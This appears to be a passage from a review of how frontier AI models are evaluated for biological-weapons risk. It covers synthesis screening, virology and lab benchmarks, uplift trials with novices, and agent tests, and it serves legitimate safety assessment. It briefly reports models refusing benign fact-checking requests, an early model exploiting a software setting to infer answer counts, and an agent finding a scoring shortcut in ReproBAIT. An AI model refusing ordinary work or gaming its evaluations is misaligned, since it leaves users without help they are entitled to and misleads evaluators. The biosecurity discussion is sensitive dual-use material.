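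The assessors then need to test whether screening works, which they can do without proposing anything dangerous. They might ban a harmless dye during the test and submit proposals, some of which use it. A good system would stop the proposals that use the dye before any machine moved, tell a responsible person and record who had submitted them. This tests the process, but it can't show whether the system would recognise a real hazard. To check that, specialists would have to judge its decisions on realistic proposals in confidence, with the laboratory's equipment disconnected.

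The results should report both the dangerous proposals a screen misses and the harmless ones it flags. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 proposals, two of which it should refuse. If the screen catches both but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, reviewers will have to read about 52 proposals, 50 of them false alarms. A looser screen might miss one of the two, but a stricter one would produce more false alarms, and tired reviewers may start approving whatever reaches them. Turner recommends that laboratories also use access controls and keep good records of who authorised the work, rather than rely on screening alone.

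### Navigation

Navigation matters little in a laboratory like AutoDNA, where robotic arms pass samples from one instrument to the next. Outside the laboratory, the concern is that autonomous vehicles could be used to deliver biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention also covers delivery. The Frontier Model Forum and Chan and colleagues list no public AI evaluation that tests for this use, though governments or developers may have run unpublished tests.

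## Testing biological knowledge with written questions

There may be no public biosecurity tests of navigation and handling, but many tests measure what language models know about biology. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that in mid-2025, fixed question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

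### Three widely used tests

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates AI models for biological risk. It covers practical virology with dual-use potential and leaves out overtly hazardous material. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

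This marking makes guessing nearly useless. Four statements allow 16 combinations of true and false, so a random guess is right about 6% of the time, and with ten statements it is right about 0.1% of the time. The marking also gives low scores to people who know the subject. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a six-statement question fully right only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The experts, who scored 22.1% on average, could therefore still have judged most of the individual statements correctly.

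FutureHouse, a research organisation, designed LAB-Bench to test whether a model would make a useful research assistant, not to measure danger. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model is given a laboratory procedure with a planted error and a description of the failed result, and must identify what went wrong. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble real ones, and point out that a malicious person could look up the correct published procedure.

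The creators later acknowledged some compromises, such as using multiple-choice answers to make marking easier and giving the model the exact figure it needed, which was less realistic. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor, found accuracy 26% to 46% lower, depending on the model and the type of task. Models read a figure well when given it as an image, but did worse when they had to find it in a full paper, and worse still when they had to find the paper too.

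The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, of which 1,273 are on biology. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a public test of hazardous knowledge that would not spread that knowledge. They therefore wrote questions on neighbouring topics, had at least two experts from different organisations check each one, and removed any that reviewers considered sensitive. To see whether the public questions were a fair stand-in, they gave two models 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public ones.

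WMDP's second purpose is to test "unlearning", which means altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge. One unlearning method lowered a model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. But in another model, the same method also removed knowledge of introductory virology, which has many legitimate uses.

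Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test far more informative about biological risk than the other two tests, because its questions draw on the practical knowledge that virologists need. WMDP's questions often reminded them of a science quiz.

### From answers to a score

A score of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same test. For the virology test, SecureBio recruited 36 experts, who answered questions in their own specialities with internet access. The comparison also depends on which expert is used. OpenAI compares its models with a strong expert, at roughly the 80th percentile, who scores 31% on this test. Experts often answer only some of the questions, which makes their individual scores unreliable. On another SecureBio test, for example, the only expert who beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered two questions.

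Software can mark multiple-choice answers exactly, but written answers need judgement. Testers usually list the points that a good answer must contain and have another language model mark answers against the list. A RAND team found in preliminary checks that such a grader matched human experts, but wanted a more rigorous study before relying on it (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*). A grader that favoured long, confident answers, for instance, could score models too highly in comparisons with people.

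Leaked answers can also inflate a score. A model may be reciting answers if its training data included the questions, a particular risk with public sets such as WMDP. For one private set, OpenAI asked scientists to write out procedures they had used themselves that were not available online. Test software can leak answers too. In a test of protein design, OpenAI found that some early versions of a model had used the name of a software setting to work out how many correct answers each problem had. Models may also find shortcuts. Chan and colleagues warn that simple statistics, such as the length of a genetic sequence, are enough to solve some tasks that appear to need biological understanding.

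Scores can also understate a model's ability if testers don't draw out its best performance. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and can involve trying different prompts, allowing more time to reason, supplying tools such as web search and switching off safety filters. OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts or further training might reveal more ability.

Refusals are a particular problem for these tests, and they affect legitimate users too. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that nearly every model he tried refused requests while he was checking the facts in a review of the field. Testers correct for refusals in different ways. Suppose a model gets 48 questions out of 100 right, gets 32 wrong and refuses 20. Its raw score is 48%. SecureBio leaves out the refused questions, which gives 60%. OpenAI counts them as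 correct, which gives 68%, a deliberate upper bound. SecureBio's method can mislead if the refused questions are unusually hard or easy. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused more than 90% of one SecureBio test, so its corrected score depended on less than a tenth of the questions.

### How current models score

Models have scored above the average virologist on the virology test for some time. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. SecureBio measured 44% for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 52% for GPT-5.5 a year later. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for the next model, and OpenAI reported 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

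The small differences between the 2026 scores may not mean much. SecureBio gives a margin of error of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, which probably reflects only how much the score varied between repeated runs. With 322 questions, choosing a different set of equally good questions could move a score by up to about five points either way. The gap between Astra and the average expert is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

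OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The expert score in the table is the 80th percentile, except on the tacit-knowledge test, where it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Answer format | Expert score | Astra, raw | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Pick all the true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
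| ProtocolQA, rewritten by OpenAI | Short written answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scores higher than strong experts on the virology test but lower on ProtocolQA, so it is neither better nor worse than them at troubleshooting in general. The conclusion from the tacit-knowledge test depends on how OpenAI treats refusals, which are equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions.

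In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models with experts on the institute's private troubleshooting questions, which require written answers. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, or roughly 83%. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every leading model the institute tested did. The institute ran each task ten times per model and used several language models as graders, whose reliability it was still working to establish.

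The institute's result looks more favourable to AI than Astra's ProtocolQA score, even though Astra is newer. The two tests use different questions and may also use different standards of comparison. OpenAI compares Astra with a strong expert, so Astra could score below that expert on ProtocolQA and still beat an average one. The institute tested only models released no later than October 2025, so current models may well do better.

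### Saturation and item response theory

As models improve, they eventually score so well on a test that it can no longer distinguish between them. This is called saturation. Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated by June 2025. Saturation can happen well below 100%, perhaps because some remaining questions are ambiguous or models refuse to answer them. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because of saturation.

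An easier answer format can make a test saturate sooner. OpenAI first used an easier version of the virology test, in which the model had to pick a single right answer. Its o1 and o3 models both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio tested both models in its stricter format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may already have been saturated.

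An overall score can also understate progress on hard questions. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. An older model and a newer one both answer all the easy questions correctly, but the older model gets two of the hard ones right and the newer model gets ten. The overall score rises only from 82% to 90%, while the score on the hard questions rises from 10% to 50%.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. In its simplest form, both are numbers on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

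P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. On a question of difficulty 0, a model with ability 2 has an 88% chance and a model with ability 3 has a 95% chance, so the question hardly separates them. On a question of difficulty 2.5, their chances are 38% and 62%, so a tester can learn much more from it about which model is better.

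Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer starts with rough guesses and adjusts them until they fit the right and wrong answers as closely as possible. A question that only the strongest models get right is rated difficult, and a model that gets difficult questions right is rated able. Fuller versions of the method also estimate how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, which can expose faulty questions, such as one that weak models get right more often than strong ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes applying the method to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The researchers could predict a model's performance from 1% to 3% of the questions.

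In August 2026, RAND's Ellison, Lee and colleagues used item response theory in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* to examine what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer help distinguish between models, but a harder set still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, so a flat score on an old test is poor evidence that progress has stopped. In theory, these difficult tasks matter more for real-world risk, but the statistics cannot confirm this.

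### Answering questions and doing laboratory work

The main objection to these tests is that answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. A model can choose the right explanation for a failed experiment even if nobody using it has the skill, equipment or patience to fix the problem. Even LABBench2, which its creators made more realistic, leaves out physical experiments, unclear goals and work that people have to revise over days or weeks. Anthropic accepts that it needs more evidence than quiz scores, which is one reason researchers also run trials with people.

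Ho and Berg think the objection is partly right. Multiple-choice questions generally do not test physical skill, and no written test shows whether somebody could get access to a suitable laboratory. But some tacit knowledge is not physical skill, and high scores on questions about that knowledge should make a sceptic somewhat more worried.

Defenders of written tests also reply that low scores are useful even if high ones are ambiguous. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

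This argument is sound only if the low score reflects the model's real ability. A model may know far more than its score reflects if it refused half the questions or if testers prompted it badly. A model tested without web search may also do much better with it, as LABBench2 found on several kinds of task. The argument no longer helps much with the most advanced models, because they score high on most of these tests. It is now more useful for smaller models and for those that have undergone unlearning.

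It is hard to tell what the leading models' high scores mean for the world. The review by Turner, who has spent about 15 years in or close to biodefence, is mainly about how far these measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. A rise from 44% to 56% on the virology test does not translate directly into a greater chance of an attack. Although SecureBio has every reason to value its own tests, its *2025 in Review* also calls the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question.

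### Checking a published score

Reed and colleagues compared the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Each report left out things that a reader would need. Their findings suggest several questions to ask of any published score:

- How many questions were there, and what were they like? Anthropic described one private set of 33 questions without giving an example. In a set that small, a single question is worth three percentage points.
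- How did experts do, and did they take the same version? Google gave no expert scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. Even then, the virologists had taken the stricter version of their test and the model the easier one.
- How hard did the testers try to get the model's best performance? A reader needs to know the exact model, its safeguards and tools, and how the testers counted refusals. None of the three reports described the testers' methods in full.
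- Could the model have seen the answers, and who or what marked its own?
- How uncertain is the score? Google gave margins of error for the virology test, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.
- What result would have changed the developer's conclusion? None of the three companies said so in concrete terms.

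## Running laboratory trials with people

Written tests don't measure how people use a model, so researchers also run trials with people. The first trials involved no laboratory work. In 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a study of whether language models helped people plan a biological attack or find information for one, and Anthropic ran a planning trial in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early studies of uplift found little or no effect. Even a large effect would not have shown that anyone could carry out the plans.

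Hong and colleagues found few earlier studies of hands-on work, and those were short, had ten participants or fewer, or both. Their trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, and had 153 novices. It was the largest and longest trial of its kind.

### How the Active Site trial worked

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The random numbers came from a public source, so outsiders could check that nobody had steered stronger candidates into one group. About four in five participants were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Before the assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models.

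The internet-only group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. Both groups could read online forums but could not post on them or ask outsiders for help. The AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help a novice without those safeguards, rather than how much the public versions would have helped.

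Participants attempted a warm-up task, three core tasks and a measurement task. The core tasks stood in for a demanding dual-use procedure. The researchers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so that someone who completed them all would not have made anything dangerous. They gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions and allowed unlimited attempts.

Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people marking their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together before passing them on. This is called blinded marking, and it prevents a marker who expects AI to help from being more generous to the AI group, even unconsciously.

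The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance, which was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Otherwise, they could have measured many outcomes and reported whichever looked best. If AI had no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes and they tested each at the usual 5% level, they would still have a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95²⁰).

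They did change some details later. For example, they lowered the pass mark for the third core task after the trial because the limited supplies they had given participants made the original mark unrealistic. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counts them as not completing the tasks, which keeps the comparison fair. For instance, if AI had kept struggling participants from giving up, excluding dropouts would have left the internet-only group more determined, on average, than the AI group.

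### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table combines results from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter summary by the same team.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
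| First core task | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measurement task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. "Risk" here means the chance of success, a usage that comes from medical statistics. For the main outcome, the ratio is (4/77) ÷ (5/76), or 0.79, so the AI group's success rate was about a fifth lower. But this result depends on only nine successes across both groups. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, in the AI group's favor.

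The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it. The trial therefore does not prove that AI gives novices no help, but it is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase.

The best result for AI was on the first core task. People with AI completed it about six days sooner, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI completed it, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Excluding the dropouts weakens this evidence, as does testing three other tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of the four tasks, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one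 significant result would be about 19%.

### Why the trial was too small

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. Based on pilot work, they expected about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference.

Forecasters also overestimated both how well novices would do alone and how much AI would help them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts for novices were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

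The low success rate matters because rare events carry little information. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without AI and researchers want to know whether AI doubles this to 13.2%. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test, which can detect harm as well as benefit, with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

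n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 317

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect. A trial would therefore need about 634 people in total, roughly four times as many as Active Site recruited.

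The researchers calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, even with a less demanding one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which is close to the chance of success when success is rare. The trial would probably have missed an effect of this size, which many governments would care about.

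### The pooled estimate and the intermediate steps

After the trial, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, a ratio of 1.42 would mean that about 28% succeed with it.

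The 1.42 figure, which a later model of biological risk uses as an input, applies to one typical task. The estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the main outcome only by coincidence.

The pooled estimate has a narrower interval because it uses about 280 successes instead of nine. But more than three quarters of those successes came from the warm-up and the first core task, so the estimate depends partly on the assumption that AI's effects on easy and hard tasks are related. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The pooled estimate is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it is less reliable than one from an analysis they had committed to in advance.

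They also broke the tasks other than the warm-up into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one of the second core task. (Active Site's shorter summary gives 16 of 17 steps.) The steps are not independent tests, because somebody who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A few strong participants can therefore put their group ahead at every step. When the researchers allowed for this by analysing how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

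The most likely explanation is that AI helped people get started and make progress, but much less often helped them finish. This is less worrying than a rise in completed work, because a half-finished weapon does not work. But people who get further in eight weeks might finish with more time. The 39 four-hour sessions came to 156 hours, only about four weeks of full-time work.

### How people used the models

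A model's best advice helps only if the user asks for it and understands it. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though photographing a failed experiment can be easier for a novice than describing it. The researchers could not count images sent to Claude, so the 40% figure covers only OpenAI's and Google's models, and the true share may be lower.

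The trial gives little evidence that participants would have done better if they had used the models more. On the first core task, the only one with enough successes to analyse, neither the number of images nor the amount of text predicted who would succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Neither finding settles whether heavy use helps, because nobody randomly assigned people to use the models more or less. People may ask more questions because they are stuck or because they are more motivated.

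Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think that it helped them less, while people without it came to think that it would have helped them more. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone do a delicate task may teach a beginner more than reading a chatbot's description of it.

### The reanalysis of the second core task

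The second core task was the only one at which the AI group did worse. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out why. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published the results in November 2026 in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

The task began with planning that people could do entirely on a computer. Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group got far enough to request materials, and 56 of them made the right choice, according to the original analysis. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most people had a good plan but lacked the practical skill to carry it out.

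The notebooks were evidence against this explanation. Many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person did in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who had requested materials, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41%, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) from the original count.

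Bad advice from the models was part of the problem. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often gave wrong answers on this task, and that people with AI submitted their first request sooner but were no more likely to get it right. The reanalysis shows how much these mistakes may have mattered. If all 60 people had had a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group.

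This estimate is probably too high. People who worked out a good plan may also have been more careful or more skilled at lab work, so the other 31 might have done worse than 41% even with the right plan. The recount also covers only the AI group, on one task. Without the same recount for the internet-only group, it can't show whether AI made people's plans better or worse.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. Better advice should prevent some of the planning failures, but only another trial could show how many more people would finish the work.

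### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory had a result more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a harmless three-day procedure. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

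Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed that three people in the AI group and two in the other group had made the intended product.

These numbers are far too small to show an effect. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this favourable to AI would still arise by chance about 26% of the time. The final totals are also hard to interpret because staff offered help to anyone who was stuck, so some people may have finished because of an expert's hint.

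The pilot's observations are more useful than its success rates. In early sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, and some people found its interruptions distracting. The o1 model seemed to avoid the first problem, but its long answers slowed people down. A written quiz would not reveal that a correct answer is too long to use during an experiment.

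Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should be designed mainly to examine how AI changes what people do, not to reach statistical significance. This is partly because people differ so much that a large enough trial may be unaffordable. But close observation cannot replace a comparison of success rates if a government needs to know how many more people could complete a task with AI. Active Site's experience suggests doing both, since its success rates were misleading without the explanation in the notebooks.

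They also recommend choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room for improvement. That works if AI has a large effect, but if the effect is modest, almost everybody will fail in both groups, as happened with Active Site's main outcome. A modest effect would be easier to detect with a task that perhaps a fifth to a half of the internet-only group can complete, ideally alongside harder tasks closer to the real concern.

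### Novices who write protocols

AI has helped people much more with written tasks. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a dual-use virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for people with only the internet. The 95% interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

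Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as making success "almost five times more likely". That is a common misreading of an odds ratio. The difference is small when success is rare but large when it is common:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
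| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The institute reported the odds ratio but not the two groups' success rates, so readers can't tell which row is closest to the actual results. In every row, though, AI makes a large difference to how many people can write a feasible protocol.

Transformer also reported that the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory. The institute describes a more limited test, in which it scored AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale and checked the scores by trying a selection of the protocols in a laboratory. This is evidence that a trained person can follow some of the protocols, but it does not show that the novices could have followed their own.

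The result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks (interval 2.6 to 6.9). Two separate studies have therefore found large effects on screen, while the largest laboratory trial found a modest and uncertain one. Differences in the tasks, models and participants could explain the gap, but the most obvious possible cause is that laboratory work demands skills a novice can't get from a screen.

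### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sceptics argue that tacit knowledge will continue to limit what novices can do with AI. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate procedures require muscle memory and trained senses, which people acquire from hands-on mentors. An article from the University of Cambridge adds that AI may help most with design, but that a weapon still needs repeated physical testing, and that moving from design to testing is hard. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of state programmes supports this view, since even trained scientists with full written instructions struggled to reproduce each other's work.

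Their opponents think assessors have greatly overstated the barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need weeks to months to learn to follow a whole protocol reliably and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which many thousands of students learn every year.

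Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, questioned three language models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for a dangerous procedure. They also cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make a bomb. They conclude that models can already guide motivated people, and that assessments that treat the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

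The trials support part of each side's case. About 80% of Active Site's novices completed the warm-up, and more than half of those with only the internet completed the first core task, which was supposed to depend on skills that people normally learn from a mentor. Most novices should have failed at these easier tasks if they needed a mentor to learn basic laboratory skills. Jia and colleagues are therefore probably right that many people can learn such skills within weeks.

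But basic skills weren't enough for most people to complete the whole sequence. Only nine of the 153 participants did, and they had advantages that a real attacker might not have. The trial provided a working laboratory and materials, and it set a separate goal for each task, so participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous procedure. On the other hand, an attacker could have more time and a stronger motive than a paid volunteer.

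The reanalysis weakens the sceptics' explanation for the second core task. Among the people who requested materials, 31 had an unworkable plan in their last attempt, while 17 had a workable plan and still failed. Planning was therefore a more common problem than carrying out a workable plan, and better models can reduce planning problems. Even so, more than half of the people with a workable plan did not succeed, perhaps because they lacked skill or ran out of time.

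Brent and McKelvey's claim that models from 2024 could already guide motivated users through the whole process has the weakest evidence. Their test was a conversation between researchers and a model, and experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Active Site's novices had newer models, yet many followed wrong advice for weeks. The extremist's bomb is also a poor comparison, because it involved chemistry, which doesn't require keeping anything alive, and because one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

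The Active Site trial doesn't clearly favour either side. Novices in 2025 were held back by bad advice as well as a lack of practical skill, and the advice is getting better as models improve. A trial with current models could show how much each problem matters. If nearly everyone had a workable plan and completion rates still barely rose, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. If completion rates rose with the quality of the plans, much of what looked like a lack of skill would turn out to have been a lack of good advice.

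### Repeating the trials

Such trials are hard to run quickly enough. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, published one co-author's lessons from the Active Site trial. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone.

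Money is less of an obstacle than the shortage of people who know how to organise a trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Once researchers have recruited the participants, adding another model costs relatively little. Future trials with experts will be even harder to run, partly because experts are difficult to recruit.

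METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using faster tests for the models released in between. If a trial found a larger effect than expected, developers could then tighten the safeguards on models already in use. Developers can't recall open-weight models, so for those the evidence would have to come before release.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest another way to make each trial useful for longer. Researchers would identify where AI helped or misled people in a large trial and turn those points into test questions for every new model. The planning mistakes in Active Site's second core task would be good candidates. A model that avoided all of them would still need testing with people, but one that repeated them would probably mislead novices in the same way.

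## Testing AI agents that use biological software

In the Active Site trial, people did the work with advice from the models. An AI agent can do some of the work itself, provided it is done on a computer. Given a goal, it can choose a program, prepare the data, run the program and explain the output. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people without an agent often need to know which tool suits the job, how to format its inputs, how to write small programs that connect it to other tools, and how to read its technical output. An agent that did all this would let more people use existing tools, even if it added nothing to biological science.

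### How an agent test differs from a quiz

A chatbot test ends with an answer, which a marker can compare with the correct one. An agent may take hundreds of actions before it delivers its result, which may be a data file, a design or a working program. It sees the result of each action, so it can recover from a mistake that would have led a chatbot to a wrong answer. It can also fail for reasons that have little to do with biology, for example by choosing the right program and then loading the wrong column of a spreadsheet.

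A language model cannot run a program by itself, so its score also depends on the harness, the software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild published biological tools and found that the harness can make a large difference. In a simple harness, the open-weight model Kimi K3 rebuilt a protein-design tool to about 72% of the original's performance. In a more elaborate one, it scored 0%, probably because it had trouble issuing commands in the required format. The scores of two other models changed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

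These figures are imprecise because each comes from very few attempts. But an assessor using only the second harness might have concluded that Kimi K3 couldn't do the task at all.

### Choices that change the result

RAND's 2026 guidance, *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, draws on tests by RAND researchers. It warns that a result depends on how assessors define, design, run, score and document a test, and that they often don't state these choices. Policymakers may then attribute a score entirely to the model when it partly reflects how the test was done.

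The difficulty of a test depends largely on what the assessors supply. An agent that receives clean, well-organised data skips work that can take a scientist weeks. Cutting off internet access stops the agent from downloading a finished solution, but it also makes the test harder than real life, where anyone can search for help.

Limits on time and money can make a capable agent look incapable. If an agent doesn't finish a task within 12 hours, the task may have been too difficult for it, or the time limit may have been too short. Evaluators can check by running a known working solution under the same limits. If that also fails, the agent's failure is weak evidence about its ability.

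The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts and the attempts are independent. Over three attempts, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7³) and about a 3% chance of succeeding every time (0.3³). A report could accurately give 66%, 30% or 3% for the same agent, depending on which measure it used. Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise the best attempt, because somebody copying a tool would probably try several times and keep the best version. A hospital that wanted to rely on the agent would care more about the chance of it succeeding every time.

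Refusals are harder to interpret in agent tests than in a quiz, because an agent may refuse halfway through a job after completing several useful steps. The refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that blocks its answer. An assessor who records only "not completed" cannot distinguish a refusal from a lack of skill, so a report is more useful if it separates refusals from failures and records how far the agent got.

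Finally, evaluators have to check that the agent actually did the task. A program can run without an error message and still produce meaningless results. An agent may also find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, as happened in ReproBAIT.

### Choosing and operating a tool

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) reports RAND's test of agents built on seven leading models, some of them open-weight. The researchers first asked the agents, which could browse the web, to pick suitable tools. Some questions described a function, such as designing a protein. Others described a realistic research scenario, and the agent had to work out which function it needed.

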